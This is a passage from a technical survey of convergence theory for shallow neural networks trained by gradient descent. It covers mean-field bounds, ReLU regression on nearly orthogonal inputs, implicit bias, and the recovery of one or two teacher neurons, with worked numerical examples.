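where L limits how fast the gradient can change. With L = 1, keeping the same bound at t = 20 as at t = 10 takes about 22,000 times as many neurons.

Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, replaced this with a bound that holds for all times at once, if the infinite network's loss falls fast enough. They follow the gap Δ_j between each neuron and its counterpart in the infinite network. Up to smaller terms, all the gaps together satisfy

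dΔ/dt = DΔ − HΔ + e.

D describes how the curvature at a neuron's own position amplifies its gap, H describes the interaction between neurons, and e is the error from sampling only m neurons, which is of order 1/√m. The size of D is at most a constant times the square root of the current loss, so the amplification fades as the loss falls. H never amplifies a gap, and it shrinks the gaps that change the output.

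The total amplification is therefore at most exp(C ∫ √loss dt) for some constant C. If the loss decays like t^(−q), this integral is finite exactly when q > 2. The gaps in the weights may still grow, since e keeps adding to them, but the combinations that grow are those that barely affect the output.

This argument works up to a time of order m^(1/6). After that, both networks have a small loss that never rises, so both outputs stay close to the target and therefore to each other. For a fixed dimension, the squared difference between the outputs is thus at most of order m^(−min(1, q/6)) at all times. Reducing this bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many neurons if q is 6 or more, and a hundred times as many if q = 3.

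When the loss decays faster than t^(−2), possibly after an initial plateau of length about log d, gradient descent can reach loss ε with numbers of neurons, training examples and steps that are all polynomial in d/ε.

The theorem covers networks in which only the first layer is trained, with the square loss and bounded starting weights. Glasgow and Bruna expect it to hold when both layers are trained, but have not checked every detail. The activation must be smooth. A smoothed ReLU qualifies when training uses the whole data distribution, but the exact ReLU does not, because the gradient is too unstable for neurons close to zero. Glasgow and Bruna believe the proof could be adapted to ReLU neurons of fixed length.

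Chizat and Bach assume convergence and deduce that the limit is optimal. Glasgow and Bruna instead assume that the loss reaches its minimum at a certain speed, and prove that this implies convergence in Wasserstein distance and that some distribution of neurons represents the target exactly. Neither theorem shows that a given problem meets its assumption. In experiments on synthetic data, the loss often fell fast enough if the target was smooth.

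### Speed, width and features

Wojtowytsch notes that the slow growth of the weights limits which functions a network can approximate by time t. As a result, for some targets in d dimensions, the squared error cannot fall faster than t^(−4/(d−2)), so these targets cannot meet the condition q > 2 when d ≥ 4. At this limiting rate, each tenfold reduction in the error multiplies the training time by 100 in ten dimensions and by ten billion in 42 dimensions.

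Convergence rates have been proved in special cases. Petit and colleagues cite a 2022 theorem that gives an exponential rate for networks with fixed output weights and linearly independent training inputs, which requires n ≤ d. Glasgow and Bruna cite a 2026 result that gives polynomial rates for ReLU networks near the solution, if the optimal distribution is smooth. Adding random noise during training can also give guarantees that hold at all times, but the running time is often exponential in the dimension.

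In practice, much smaller networks behave like the infinitely wide limit. Chizat and Bach trained ReLU networks with two-dimensional inputs on labels from a teacher network with four neurons. Networks with 10 and 100 neurons reached the solution, but one with five did not. This is consistent with Safran and Shamir's experiments on networks with more neurons than the teacher.

Chizat and Bach also compared gradient descent with a convex method that fixes neurons on a grid and trains only their output weights. The number of grid neurons must grow exponentially with the dimension, whereas gradient descent needed only slightly more neurons than the target has. The trained neurons moved to useful positions, so the network passed the direct test of feature learning and did better than this particular set of fixed features.

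The convergence theorems do not guarantee such an advantage. They describe the loss at the end of training, but not how far the neurons turn or how many examples training needs. Starting weights that cover every direction already contain all the features a fixed-feature method would use, and with infinitely many neurons such a method can also reach the lowest loss.

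## ReLU regression on nearly uncorrelated inputs

Dana and colleagues proved in 2025 that a few dozen ReLU neurons can fit a thousand real-valued labels exactly if the inputs are almost perpendicular to one another. Unlike the mean-field theorems, their result doesn't assume infinite width or convergence.

### The theorem and its two conditions

The network's sum is multiplied by the mean-field factor 1/m. Gradient flow, again sped up by a factor of m, trains both layers on the square loss. As before, r_i = y_i − f(x_i) is the remaining error on example i. The starting weights are random, with w_j equally likely to point in any direction and a_j equally likely to be positive or negative.

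If m is at least 4 log(n/ε), then with probability at least 1 − ε over the starting weights, the training loss converges to zero. Late in training, it falls exponentially at a rate of at least order 1/n. The labels can be arbitrary, as long as none is zero.

The starting weights must satisfy |a_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖ for every neuron. The conservation law for a_j² − ‖w_j‖² then prevents any a_j from changing sign. PyTorch's default settings usually violate this condition. They draw each weight uniformly between −1/√k and 1/√k, where k is the number of inputs to the layer, so in high dimension ‖w_j‖ is about 0.58, while |a_j| is at most 0.15 in a network with 47 neurons. Dana and colleagues draw w_j first, then give a_j a random sign and a size that exceeds ‖w_j‖ by a random amount.

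The other condition limits the correlations between inputs. Let N be the n × n matrix of inner products x_i · x_k, with zeros on the diagonal, and let ‖N‖ be the largest factor by which N can stretch a vector. The theorem requires

‖N‖ < (R_min²/√n) × (y_min/y_max),

where R_min is the smallest input norm, and y_min and y_max are the smallest and largest absolute values of the labels. For 1,000 inputs of length 1 with labels ±1, the limit is 0.032. One correlated pair among otherwise orthogonal inputs could have an inner product of up to that size. If all pairs had the same positive inner product, it could be at most about 0.00003.

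Inputs that satisfy this condition are linearly independent, so ordinary linear regression could fit the same labels. The theorem shows that training does not get stuck on such data even though the loss is non-convex, but it does not show that the network can fit labels a linear model cannot.

### Why the loss cannot stall

The proof follows the Polyak–Łojasiewicz ratio

μ(t) = m‖∇L‖² / L

along the path of training. Under the sped-up gradient flow, dL/dt = −m‖∇L‖² = −μL, so the loss at time t is L(0) times e^(−μ̄t), where μ̄ is the average of μ up to time t. If this average stays above a positive constant, the loss goes to zero. The usual Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality asks for a lower bound on μ at all weights, which dead neurons rule out for ReLU networks. Dana and colleagues need the bound only at the weights that training visits.

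**The ratio is positive if every example has an active neuron.** The gradient for w_j combines the inputs on which neuron j is active, each weighted by its error. If the inputs are nearly orthogonal, these terms cannot cancel one another. This gives

μ ≥ (2/n) (R_min² − ‖N‖) × the minimum over i of (1/m) Σ a_j²,

where the sum runs over the neurons that are active on example i.

**Each example keeps at least one active neuron of the correct sign.** Suppose y_i > 0 and at least one neuron with a_j > 0 is active on x_i at the start. Among the neurons with a_j > 0, let j be the one with the largest w_j · x_i. If this value came close to zero, the neurons with a_j > 0 would add almost nothing to f(x_i) and the others could only lower it, so the error r_i would be at least about y_i. Example i would then contribute at least about a_j y_min R_min²/n to the growth of w_j · x_i, while the other examples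 together could subtract at most a_j ‖N‖‖r‖/n, where r is the vector of errors. Under the correlation condition, the second bound is smaller, so w_j · x_i would rise before it reached zero. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative labels.

**Random starting weights include such neurons with high probability if m is large enough.** A random neuron has the right sign with probability ½ and is active on x_i with probability ½. The probability that none of the m neurons has both properties for a given example is therefore (3/4)^m, and the probability that this happens for at least one of the n examples is at most n(3/4)^m. This is below ε when m ≥ 4 log(n/ε).

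The condition |a_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖ also gives the final rate. It implies that the average of a_j² over the network, counting only neurons active on x_i, is at least |f(x_i)|/‖x_i‖. Once the outputs are close to the labels, this lower bound is close to |y_i|/‖x_i‖, and μ is at least about 0.59 R_min² y_min/(R_max n), where R_max is the largest input norm. Early in training, the outputs can be near zero, which makes |f(x_i)|/‖x_i‖ near zero too, so small starting weights can delay convergence but do not prevent it.

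The claim that any starting scale works needs a qualification, because the proof bounds ‖r‖ by its starting value and tacitly assumes that L(0) is at most ½y_max². This holds if the starting outputs are zero. Larger starting outputs raise L(0), and ‖N‖ must then be smaller in proportion to 1/√L(0). In high dimension this matters only for very large weights. With d = 4 million, 47 neurons and inputs of length 1, weights of length 10 in both layers give starting outputs of about 0.005. Weights of length 1,000 give outputs of about 50, and the correlations must then be about 50 times smaller. The restriction is unnecessary when the inputs are exactly orthogonal.

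### A thousand examples

For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, 4 log(n/ε) is 46.05, so 47 neurons suffice on data that meet the correlation condition. With 47 neurons the bound n(3/4)^m is 0.0013, and 41 neurons are enough to bring it below 0.01. The lazy-training theorem of Du and colleagues, which also covers inputs far from orthogonal, requires about 10^19 neurons. If the inputs have length 1 and the labels are ±1, the late rate is at least 0.00059, so a hundredfold drop in the loss takes at most about 7,900 units of time.

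A width of order log n is also necessary when the inputs are orthogonal. The other examples then don't affect w_j · x_i, so a neuron that is inactive on x_i never becomes active on it. With ten neurons, about 56 of the 1,000 examples would start with no active neuron of the correct sign, and the network would never fit them.

For random inputs, Dana and colleagues require 8 log(n/ε) neurons, or 93 here, and a dimension of at least a constant times n² + n log(1/ε). The failure probability now covers the data as well as the weights, and splitting it equally between the two would require only 49 neurons. The dimension requirement is more demanding, because for random inputs of length 1, ‖N‖ is about 2√(n/d), which is below 1/√n only if d exceeds about 4n², or four million. If the largest label is ten times the smallest, the dimension must be a hundred times larger.

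### What goes wrong when the second layer starts small

Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with labels 2 and −1, and both neurons start with w = (1, 1) and a = 0. The inputs are orthogonal and each neuron is active on both, but |a_j| is smaller than ‖w_j‖.

At the start, da/dt is ½(2 − 1) = ½ for both neurons, so the larger label makes both output weights positive. Because the second label is negative, both neurons respond less and less to the second input until they are inactive on it, while still fitting the first. The output on the second input then stays at zero, and the loss converges to ¼.

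Dana and colleagues proved that this happens for a range of starting weights, provided that y_1 is large and |y_2/y_1| is neither too small nor too close to 1. If the output weights had started at √2 and −√2, they would have kept their signs, and each neuron would have fitted one label.

The starting condition is not enough by itself either, because it also holds in Boursier and Flammarion's early-alignment failure, where the inputs are strongly correlated.

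### Between 1/n and 1/√n

For orthogonal inputs, Dana and colleagues describe the speed of training in more detail. If the dimension is large enough, neurons with positive a_j switch off on all examples with negative labels, and vice versa, within time of order n. Training then splits into two separate problems, one for each sign.

At the start, the weights are of order 1 and μ is of order 1/n, and μ rises as the weights grow. Suppose that each neuron is active on its own group of k examples, all labelled +1 or all labelled −1. To fit them, the neuron needs |a_j|‖w_j‖ = m√k, because the k inputs are perpendicular and the network divides by m. If |a_j| = ‖w_j‖, the loss then falls at a rate between 2√k/n and 4√k/n. With 10,000 examples, the rate is at least 0.002 if 100 neurons each fit 100 examples, and at least 0.02 if a single neuron fits them all. With one neuron per example, the rate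 is of order 1/n. For a fixed number of neurons, it never exceeds order 1/√n.

When a fixed number of neurons each fit one group, the loss falls in steps. A neuron's squared length has to grow from order 1 to order √n, and the loss hardly changes until the end of this growth. The drop for group j comes at a time of about

√(nm) log(nm) / (4 × the root-mean-square label in group j).

With n = 10,000 and two groups whose labels have sizes 2 and 1, the drops come at times of about 175 and 350. The fraction of the total time that each drop takes shrinks like 1/log n. Since log n is only about 14 for a million examples, the drops are clearly separate only in very high dimensions.

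Dana and colleagues conjecture that ordinary random starts lead to a final rate of order 1/√n with high probability. They trained 500 networks on orthogonal inputs in 2,000 dimensions, with n between 1,000 and 2,000. All four of their measures of the rate fell roughly like 1/√n, which is suggestive but covers only a factor of two in n.

### From √d examples to d

The theorem for random inputs covers on the order of √d examples. In 100 dimensions, the estimate d > 4n² allows about five. In experiments in the same dimension with about 39 neurons, networks almost always reached zero loss with up to 2,900 examples and almost never with 3,100 or more. Even above that threshold, the final loss was only about 0.6 percent of its starting value. A linear rule can fit only 100 arbitrary labels in that dimension.

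The threshold grew linearly with d at fixed width and sublinearly with m at fixed dimension. Networks that fit the data exist well above this threshold, so the failures come from training. Some of the failed runs may have been slow, because Dana and colleagues trained each network for only about 1,500 steps and counted any run that had not converged by then as a failure.

The gap between √d and d arises largely because the proof allows the errors on the other examples to line up with the inner products in the worst possible way, so their combined effect on one example can be of order n/√d. If the errors behaved as if they were independent of the inner products, the effect would be only about √(n/d), which is small when n is much smaller than d. Proving convergence for a number of examples proportional to d would require showing that the errors do not line up this way during training.

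One exception has 2d examples, consisting of an orthogonal basis and the negatives of its vectors. These inputs satisfy a modified condition because no neuron can be active on both x and −x. The argument fails if the paired vectors are only nearly opposite.

### Which solution a small start selects

More than one network can fit the labels, and the convergence theorem does not determine which one training reaches. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) had already answered this for exactly orthogonal inputs and small starting weights in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss and orthogonal inputs*. Their network has no factor 1/m, and its starting weights are Gaussian with scale λ and satisfy |a_j| = ‖w_j‖. If λ is small enough, gradient flow reaches zero loss. As λ goes to zero, the final weights approach weights that have the smallest sum of squares among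 all those that fit the data.

With inputs of length 1, this solution is

f(x) = σ(v_+ · x) − σ(v_− · x),

where v_+ is the sum of y_i x_i over the positive labels and v_− is the sum of |y_i| x_i over the negative ones. Suppose that there are 100 labels of each sign, all of size 1. The two-neuron solution has a sum of squared weights of 40. Using one neuron per example would give 400, and representing the linear function that fits the data would give about 57.

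Training reaches this solution in stages. All the neurons that matter first turn toward v_+ or v_− while they are still tiny. If the positive labels have the larger sum of squares, the neurons along v_+ then grow and fit those labels while those along v_− remain tiny. The network stays near a saddle until the neurons along v_− have grown too. For example, suppose 100 labels equal 2, 100 equal −1, and λ is 10^−6. The loss drops from 1.25 to about 0.25 after roughly 140 units of time and stays there until about time 280.

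Boursier and colleagues also trained 60 neurons on two one-dimensional points, x = −0.5 with label −1 and x = 2 with label 1, with a second input coordinate fixed at 1. A straight line fits both points, but the network learned a function with two bends. The formula for the limit, adjusted for the lengths of the inputs, gives σ(0.4x + 0.2) − σ(0.8 − 0.4x). This function matches the straight line between the two points and has half the line's slope outside them.

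The result on the selected solution needs a much wider network than convergence does. At least one neuron with positive a_j must start out active on all the positive examples, and one with negative a_j on all the negative ones. With 20 positive examples, only about one random neuron in two million meets the first condition. Boursier and colleagues expected that narrower networks would still reach zero loss, but with more than two bends and a larger sum of squares. Dana and colleagues proved that networks with width of order log n do reach zero loss. The scale λ must also shrink exponentially with n, and any correlations between inputs must be of order λ or smaller.

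These networks learn features by the direct test, since their neurons turn toward directions that the labels determine. Boursier and colleagues do not bound the test error, so their result does not show an advantage over fixed features.

### Finite steps and nearly orthogonal inputs

Even for a single ReLU neuron, gradient descent need not select the solution with the smallest norm. Vardi and Shamir showed in 2021 that no general rule of this kind holds for arbitrary data. For a single leaky ReLU neuron that fits the data, gradient descent selects the solution closest to its starting weights.

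Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, train only the first layer, using gradient descent with finite steps on random inputs in a dimension of order n² or more. Their main network has two neurons with output weights +1 and −1. Both neurons must start active on every example, with small outputs. After one step, the positive neuron is active on exactly the examples with positive labels and the negative neuron on exactly those with negative labels. This pattern stays fixed, so each neuron performs linear regression on its own class.

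The limit fits all the labels but differs from the smallest-norm solution. Let R² be the average squared length of an input, and let n_+ and n_− be the numbers of positive and negative labels. For labels of size 1, the positive neuron ends at a distance of order √n_−/R from its counterpart in the smallest-norm solution. Lai and colleagues describe this as remarkably close, but the counterpart has a length of order √n_+/R. Both shrink as the dimension grows, and their ratio does not go to zero.

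A calculation with exactly orthogonal inputs shows the source of the difference. If the weights start near zero, the loss is summed over the examples and the step size is c/R², the first step moves the positive neuron's value on each negative example to about −c. The neuron is then inactive on these examples, so later steps never remove the part of its weights that came from them, which has length c√n_−/R. With c = ½ and equally many labels of each sign, this part is half as long as the smallest-norm solution. With smaller steps, the neuron would become inactive sooner and keep less of this part, which is consistent with the result of Boursier and colleagues for gradient flow.

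Whether both neurons start out active on every example depends on the data, and random weights are very unlikely to meet this requirement. With ten nearly orthogonal examples and one neuron of each sign, a random start has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving every example an active neuron whose sign matches its label. In a simulation with ten examples in 2,000 dimensions, a random start failed to reach a global minimum. In 50 dimensions, a single neuron ended at the smallest-norm linear fit to some subset of the examples, with negative labels replaced by zero, and the subset depended on the start. For more than two neurons, the theorem requires each example to start out active on exactly one neuron of the matching sign. Even for nearly orthogonal inputs, it is still unknown which solution gradient descent selects from an ordinary random start.

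## Recovering one or two hidden ReLU neurons

When the inputs are Gaussian and a small teacher network generates the labels, the question of which solution training selects becomes whether the student network recovers the teacher's weights. Several theorems show that it does when the teacher has one or two neurons.

In these theorems the second-layer weights stay fixed at 1, and training minimizes the population square loss, which amounts to having unlimited data. Most of the theorems, including Xu and Du's for gradient descent, assume exact gradients with no sampling noise.

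### One neuron learning one neuron

Let the teacher be σ(v · x) with ‖v‖ = 1, and the student σ(w · x). The loss is half the average of (σ(w · x) − σ(v · x))². An algorithm called Isotron solves this problem under very weak assumptions. In *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) asked when ordinary gradient methods solve it too. They note that the theory of very wide networks whose weights stay near their starting values cannot explain even this case.

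Some assumption on the inputs is necessary. Suppose each of d inputs equals plus or minus a different coordinate vector, and the teacher labels them all 1/√d. The starting weights have independent random coordinates, and each input's sign is chosen so that the neuron being trained starts out inactive on it with probability at least ½. Because the inputs are orthogonal, the neuron stays inactive on any input where it starts out inactive. With probability at least 1 − e^(−d/8), it starts out inactive on at least a quarter of the inputs, and the loss then never falls below 1/(8d), compared with 1/(2d) for a network that outputs zero. For d = 100, the chance that it starts out inactive on fewer than a quarter is at most about four in a million. (Yehudai and Shamir state the probability with d/4 in the exponent, but the inequality they use gives d/8.)

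The theorem of Dana and colleagues applies to these inputs, and a few dozen neurons would fit the labels. With only one neuron, no other neuron can fit the inputs on which it is inactive.

This data set is a problem because its inputs sit in a few isolated places. Yehudai and Shamir therefore assume that the inputs are spread out. For every w, the density of the inputs projected onto the plane through w and v must be at least p everywhere within some distance ρ of the origin. Standard Gaussian inputs satisfy this in any dimension, for example with ρ = 2 and p ≈ 0.022.

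Under this assumption, the gradient points away from v at most weights. The dot product of the gradient with w − v is the average of

(σ(w · x) − σ(v · x)) σ′(w · x) (w · x − v · x),

which is never negative because σ is increasing. On inputs that activate both neurons it equals (w · x − v · x)². The spread condition ensures that enough such inputs exist, unless w points almost exactly opposite to v. A small step against the gradient then brings w closer to v.

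If ‖w − v‖ < 1 at the start, the angle between w and v is below 90 degrees, and it stays below 90 degrees because the distance only shrinks. Under gradient flow, the squared distance falls at least as fast as e^(−λt) with λ = ρ⁴p/210. Gradient descent with a small step size also converges exponentially, and SGD reaches any chosen accuracy with high probability. For Gaussian inputs λ is about 0.0016, so the bound guarantees a hundredfold drop in the squared distance within about 2,800 units of time. Close to the solution the actual rate is 1, and the same drop takes about 4.6 units.

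A small random start satisfies ‖w − v‖ < 1 with probability close to ½. The condition is equivalent to w · v > ½‖w‖². When each coordinate of w is much smaller than 1/d, the right side is negligible, so w only needs a positive inner product with v. With d = 100 and coordinates of typical size 0.001, the probability is about 48 percent.

Nearly all of the other half of the starts succeed too if the input distribution is spherically symmetric. Yehudai and Shamir prove that the angle between w and v then never increases under gradient flow, and that w cannot shrink to zero unless it points exactly opposite to v. Gradient flow therefore converges exponentially from almost every start with ‖w‖ ≤ 2. A Gaussian start with variance 1/d meets these conditions except with probability exponentially small in d. With Gaussian inputs, a neuron that starts exactly opposite to v shrinks toward the origin,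 where the loss is ¼.

The angle argument fails for less symmetric inputs. Yehudai and Shamir ran gradient descent in the plane with Gaussian inputs centered at (0, 1) and v = (1, 0). From three starting points on the far side of the origin, the angle to v first grew, but every run eventually reached v. They left a high-probability guarantee for such inputs as an open problem.

For the leaky ReLU, gradient descent with a small step size converges exponentially from any start whenever the inputs span all directions, because the same dot product is at least α²λ_min‖w − v‖², where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of x xᵀ. On the d isolated inputs above, λ_min is 1/d, so a leaky neuron converges on data where a ReLU neuron fails, though only at a rate of order α²/d.

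### Extra neurons slow the final approach

Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, proved that giving the student more neurons than a one-neuron teacher, a natural way to make training more reliable, slows convergence. With one student neuron, the loss falls exponentially. With m ≥ 2 student neurons and a small Gaussian start, gradient descent still reaches the teacher, but after T further steps the loss is at most of order m⁴‖v‖²/(ηT)³. They also proved a lower bound of order 1/t³ for gradient flow, so the slowdown is not a weakness of the proof.

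Two student neurons are enough to show the cause. Suppose ‖v‖ = 1 and the neurons are placed symmetrically on either side of v, each with component h along v, and with components s and −s perpendicular to it. The component h converges to ½ exponentially fast, after which the two weight vectors add up to v. On any input that activates both neurons, the student's output is then w_1 · x + w_2 · x = v · x, which is correct. On any input that activates neither, both networks output zero. The student is therefore wrong only on inputs that activate exactly one neuron.

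These inputs fill a thin wedge whose probability is proportional to s, and the error there is also proportional to s. The loss is therefore of order s³, and for small s it is about 4s³/(3π). An ordinary minimum has a loss that grows like the square of the distance, which gives exponential convergence. Here the gradient is only of order s², and gradient flow gives

ds/dt ≈ −(2/π)s², so s ≈ π/(2t) and the loss ≈ 1.6/t³.

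A single neuron that starts near zero and points along v reaches a loss of 10^−6 after 12 units of time and 10^−12 after 26. Two neurons that start well apart take roughly 120 units of time to reach the first loss and 12,000 to reach the second.

For larger m, Xu and Du track the sum of the distances between the neurons' components perpendicular to v. This sum cannot shrink faster than 1/t, and its cube bounds the loss from below. The sum is always zero for a single neuron, which explains why the slowdown does not occur there. It is also zero if all student neurons start out identical or parallel to v. The loss does fall exponentially from those starts, but a random start produces them with probability zero.

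The convergence proof has three phases. While the weights are tiny, every neuron turns toward v. The neurons then grow together until their sum is close to v, and finally the loss decays like 1/t³. During the last phase the gradient shrinks like 1/t², so the neurons travel only a finite distance. Each neuron's length stays between ‖v‖/(4m) and 4‖v‖/m, which keeps it away from zero, where the loss is not differentiable.

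The theorem requires extremely small starting weights. Their allowed scale contains the factor m^(−4226), which is about 10^(−1272) for two neurons. Xu and Du saw the same 1/t³ decay in experiments with a scale of 0.1, for every m ≥ 2 they tried, so the requirement looks like an artifact of the proof. The slowdown matters mainly when one wants a very small loss.

### Two teacher neurons: the stationary points

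With two teacher neurons, the student has to divide the work. Li and colleagues study the teacher

σ(v_1 · x) + σ(v_2 · x), with ‖v_1‖ = ‖v_2‖ = 1 and an angle φ of at most 90 degrees between v_1 and v_2.

The student has two neurons of the same form, the inputs are standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and gradient flow trains w_1 and w_2.

Let b be the unit vector along the bisector v_1 + v_2. If both student neurons lie along b, the network is a single neuron in disguise, and only the sum of the two lengths matters. The best sum is

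r_+ = (2/π) [(π − φ/2) cos(φ/2) + sin(φ/2)],

with φ in radians. Li and colleagues prove that every stationary point with both weight vectors nonzero belongs to one of the following groups, up to swapping the two neurons:

- the teacher itself, w_1 = v_1 and w_2 = v_2, which is the global minimum;
- points on the bisector line, where the neurons both point along b with lengths adding up to r_+, both point along −b with lengths adding up to a smaller number r_−, or have weights r_+ b and −r_− b;
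- points outside the teacher's plane, which exist when d ≥ 3, where the neurons lean away from b by equal angles in opposite directions perpendicular to that plane.

At 90 degrees, r_+ is 1.511 and r_− is 0.097. At the out-of-plane points, the neurons have length about 0.85 and lean about 29 degrees away from b, and the loss is about 0.074.

Every point in the last two groups is a saddle, with a direction in which the loss curves downward. The loss therefore has no spurious local minimum with both weights nonzero. Tian conjectured this in 2017 for two-neuron networks, and the theorem proves it for angles up to 90 degrees.

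The proof sets the gradient to zero, which gives one vector equation per student neuron. These equations require the parts of w_1 and w_2 outside the teacher's plane to be parallel, so at any stationary point the student and teacher weights together span at most three dimensions, whatever the input dimension. If either neuron lies outside the teacher's plane, both must also have zero component along v_1 − v_2. This leaves two two-dimensional problems, one where both neurons lie in the plane and one where at least one lies outside it. The second reduces to a scalar equation with exactly one root.

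### Almost every start reaches the teacher

The classification leads to the main theorem, which states that gradient flow converges to (v_1, v_2) or (v_2, v_1) from every pair of starting weights outside a set of measure zero. The theorem holds for starting weights of any scale and in any dimension d ≥ 2.

One exception is starting with w_1 = w_2. Both neurons then always receive the same gradient, so they stay identical and cannot match two different teacher neurons.

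To prove the theorem, Li and colleagues first show that the trajectory stays bounded and has finite total length, so it converges to a single point. The starting weights that lead to a saddle form a set of measure zero because each saddle has a downhill direction, as in the 2016 results for smooth functions. The remaining difficulty is that a neuron may shrink to zero, where the ReLU loss is not differentiable and the usual saddle argument does not apply.

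Near w_1 = 0, the direction of w_1 turns at a speed proportional to 1/‖w_1‖, so the equations blow up. Li and colleagues describe w_1 by its length and direction and rescale time so that all speeds are multiplied by ‖w_1‖. In these variables the motion is smooth even at length zero. They then show that the motion expands volume around almost every point where a neuron could vanish. Any set of starting weights that stays near such points forever must therefore have zero volume, since otherwise its volume would grow without limit inside a bounded region.

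The expansion argument fails at two points. At each, one student neuron equals a teacher neuron and the other has shrunk to zero while pointing directly away from the remaining teacher neuron. This corresponds to the single neuron that starts opposite to v. A finer calculation shows that the trajectories ending at these points lie on lower-dimensional surfaces, which again have zero volume.

The theorem gives no convergence rate, and a trajectory that starts close enough to the exceptional set can stay near a saddle for an arbitrarily long time.

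### A small start: gather, grow, split

Gradient descent reaches the teacher much more predictably from small starting weights. While both neurons are tiny, they barely affect each other's gradients, and each turns toward the direction most correlated with the teacher's output. For two teacher neurons, this direction is the bisector b.

Once both neurons point along b, their lengths r_1 and r_2 follow

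dr_1/dt = dr_2/dt = ½(r_+ − r_1 − r_2).

The gap between the sum of the lengths and r_+ shrinks like e^(−t), and the sum comes within one percent of r_+ after about 4.6 units of time. The difference between the lengths does not change, so it stays small if both neurons started with small weights. The pair therefore moves toward the saddle at which both neurons have the weight vector r_s b, where r_s = r_+/2.

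At φ = 90 degrees,

r_s = (1/π)(3π/4 + 1)/√2 ≈ 0.755.

The student's loss there is about 0.089, which is 87 percent below the 0.659 loss of a network that outputs zero, even though the student has not learned the two teacher neurons separately.

Li and colleagues prove that a trajectory starting from Gaussian weights of typical size at most order 1/√d comes as close as desired to this saddle within a fixed time, except with probability exponentially small in d. The constant in front of 1/√d depends on how close the trajectory should come.

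Moving the neurons apart along v_1 − v_2, one in each direction, lowers the loss. Near the saddle this split grows like e^(μt), with

μ = 2 sin(φ/2)/(π r_s).

At 90 degrees, μ = √2/(π × 0.755) ≈ 0.596. A split perpendicular to the teacher's plane also lowers the loss, but grows at half this rate. Shifting length from one neuron to the other leaves the loss unchanged, and the other directions raise it.

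The table shows how the saddle depends on the teacher's angle.

| Angle φ | Length of each neuron at the saddle | Loss at the saddle | Escape rate μ | Time for the split to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.755 | 0.089 | 0.596 | 3.9 |
| 45° | 0.930 | 0.012 | 0.262 | 8.8 |
| 10° | 0.996 | 0.00014 | 0.056 | 41 |

When the angle between the teacher neurons is small, one direction fits them almost perfectly, so separating the student neurons lowers the loss very little. At an angle of 10 degrees, someone who watched only the loss would probably stop training at the saddle.

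The early alignment in Boursier and Flammarion's three-point example looks similar, but the neurons never separate. With finite data, gradient descent pulls two neurons the same way if they are active on the same examples, however different their directions are. With Gaussian inputs, any difference in direction means that some inputs activate only one of the two neurons, so the difference affects their gradients.

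### Why escape takes longer in high dimension

The time spent at the saddle depends on how large the split already is on arrival. Let s be the distance between the two neurons along v_1 − v_2, and r their common length on the way to the saddle. Expanding the flow near the bisector gives

ds/dt ≈ μ (r_s/r) s,

while r itself initially grows at speed r_s. Dividing the two equations shows that s grows like r^μ. If the neurons start with length r_0 and split s_0, the split on arrival is therefore about s_0/r_0^μ, and growing from there to a fixed size takes about

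(1/μ) log(r_0^μ/s_0).

Li and colleagues prove this formula rigorously, up to a bounded error.

The dimension d affects the time estimate through s_0. A random vector of length r_0 in d dimensions has a component of only about r_0/√d along any given direction, including v_1 − v_2. Making up the factor of √d through exponential growth takes an extra log(d)/(2μ) units of time. At 90 degrees with r_0 = 0.001, the estimate is about 8.5 units for d = 100 and 12.4 for d = 10,000.

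If one instead fixes the variance of each starting weight, r_0 grows like √d, which shortens the escape time. With both effects, the escape time grows like ½ log d. In experiments with a typical starting weight of 10^−4, Li and colleagues fitted the escape time against log d and found slopes of 0.48 and 0.55. The time from escape to reaching the teacher hardly depended on d.

The starting weights must also be small enough for s to end up much larger than the split outside the teacher's plane. The d − 2 directions outside the plane begin with a combined split of about r_0, which is √d times larger than s_0. This split grows at half the rate of s, so it is only about √(r_0√d) when s reaches order 1. That is small if r_0 is much smaller than 1/√d, which is roughly what the theorem assumes.

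The theorem also requires the neurons to start with comparable lengths, positive components along b, and components of opposite sign along v_1 − v_2. A Gaussian start satisfies the two sign conditions with probability one in eight. Convergence is still almost sure from the other starts, but nobody has proved a bound on how long it takes. Li and colleagues list it as an open problem to prove an escape-time bound that holds with high probability from a random start.

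### Equal signs, equal widths and larger networks

The result depends on the teacher's two neurons having the same output weight. If the output weights differ, the linear part of the target already has a component along v_1 − v_2, so the student doesn't have to find that direction through the weaker quadratic part, which is harder to learn according to the theory of leap complexity.

Two hidden ReLU neurons are harder to recover when the teacher's output weights have opposite signs. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, studied two ReLU neurons without biases on unlimited Gaussian data, with the student's output weights always set to their optimal values. They found no spurious local minima when the teacher's output weights were both 1. When the weights were −1 and 1, they found local minima in which both student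 neurons align with the same teacher neuron. The share of starting weights that lead to these minima shrinks as the angle between the teacher neurons grows.

Sandbrink and colleagues also found a failure on finite data when they trained a single neuron with a bias and a trainable output weight. Neurons that started at too large an angle to the teacher often turned away from it, and their bends moved past the edge of the data. The theorems that assume unlimited Gaussian inputs rule this out because such data have no edge.

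The theorem of Li and colleagues covers gradient flow. Gradient descent with finite steps could jump across the region near zero that the proof analyzes closely. The theorem also doesn't estimate how many examples a student network would need or compare the student with fixed features.

The argument does not extend simply to more neurons, partly because the conclusion becomes false. Safran and Shamir found that the loss has spurious local minima when each network has six to 20 neurons and the teacher's weight vectors are orthogonal. Their experiments found none for three to five neurons, but there is no proof that none exist.

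The analysis of the early phase extends to more than two neurons. For any number of teacher neurons with the same pairwise angle of at most 90 degrees, Li and colleagues show that their average direction is the unique best direction for a tiny student neuron, so all the student neurons should initially gather there. The later phase is harder to extend. Two student neurons can separate within the teacher's plane in essentially one way, apart from which student goes to which teacher neuron, but k neurons can split in k − 1 independent directions, and several may follow the same teacher neuron or settle between two. The reduction to three dimensions also relies on having only two student neurons.

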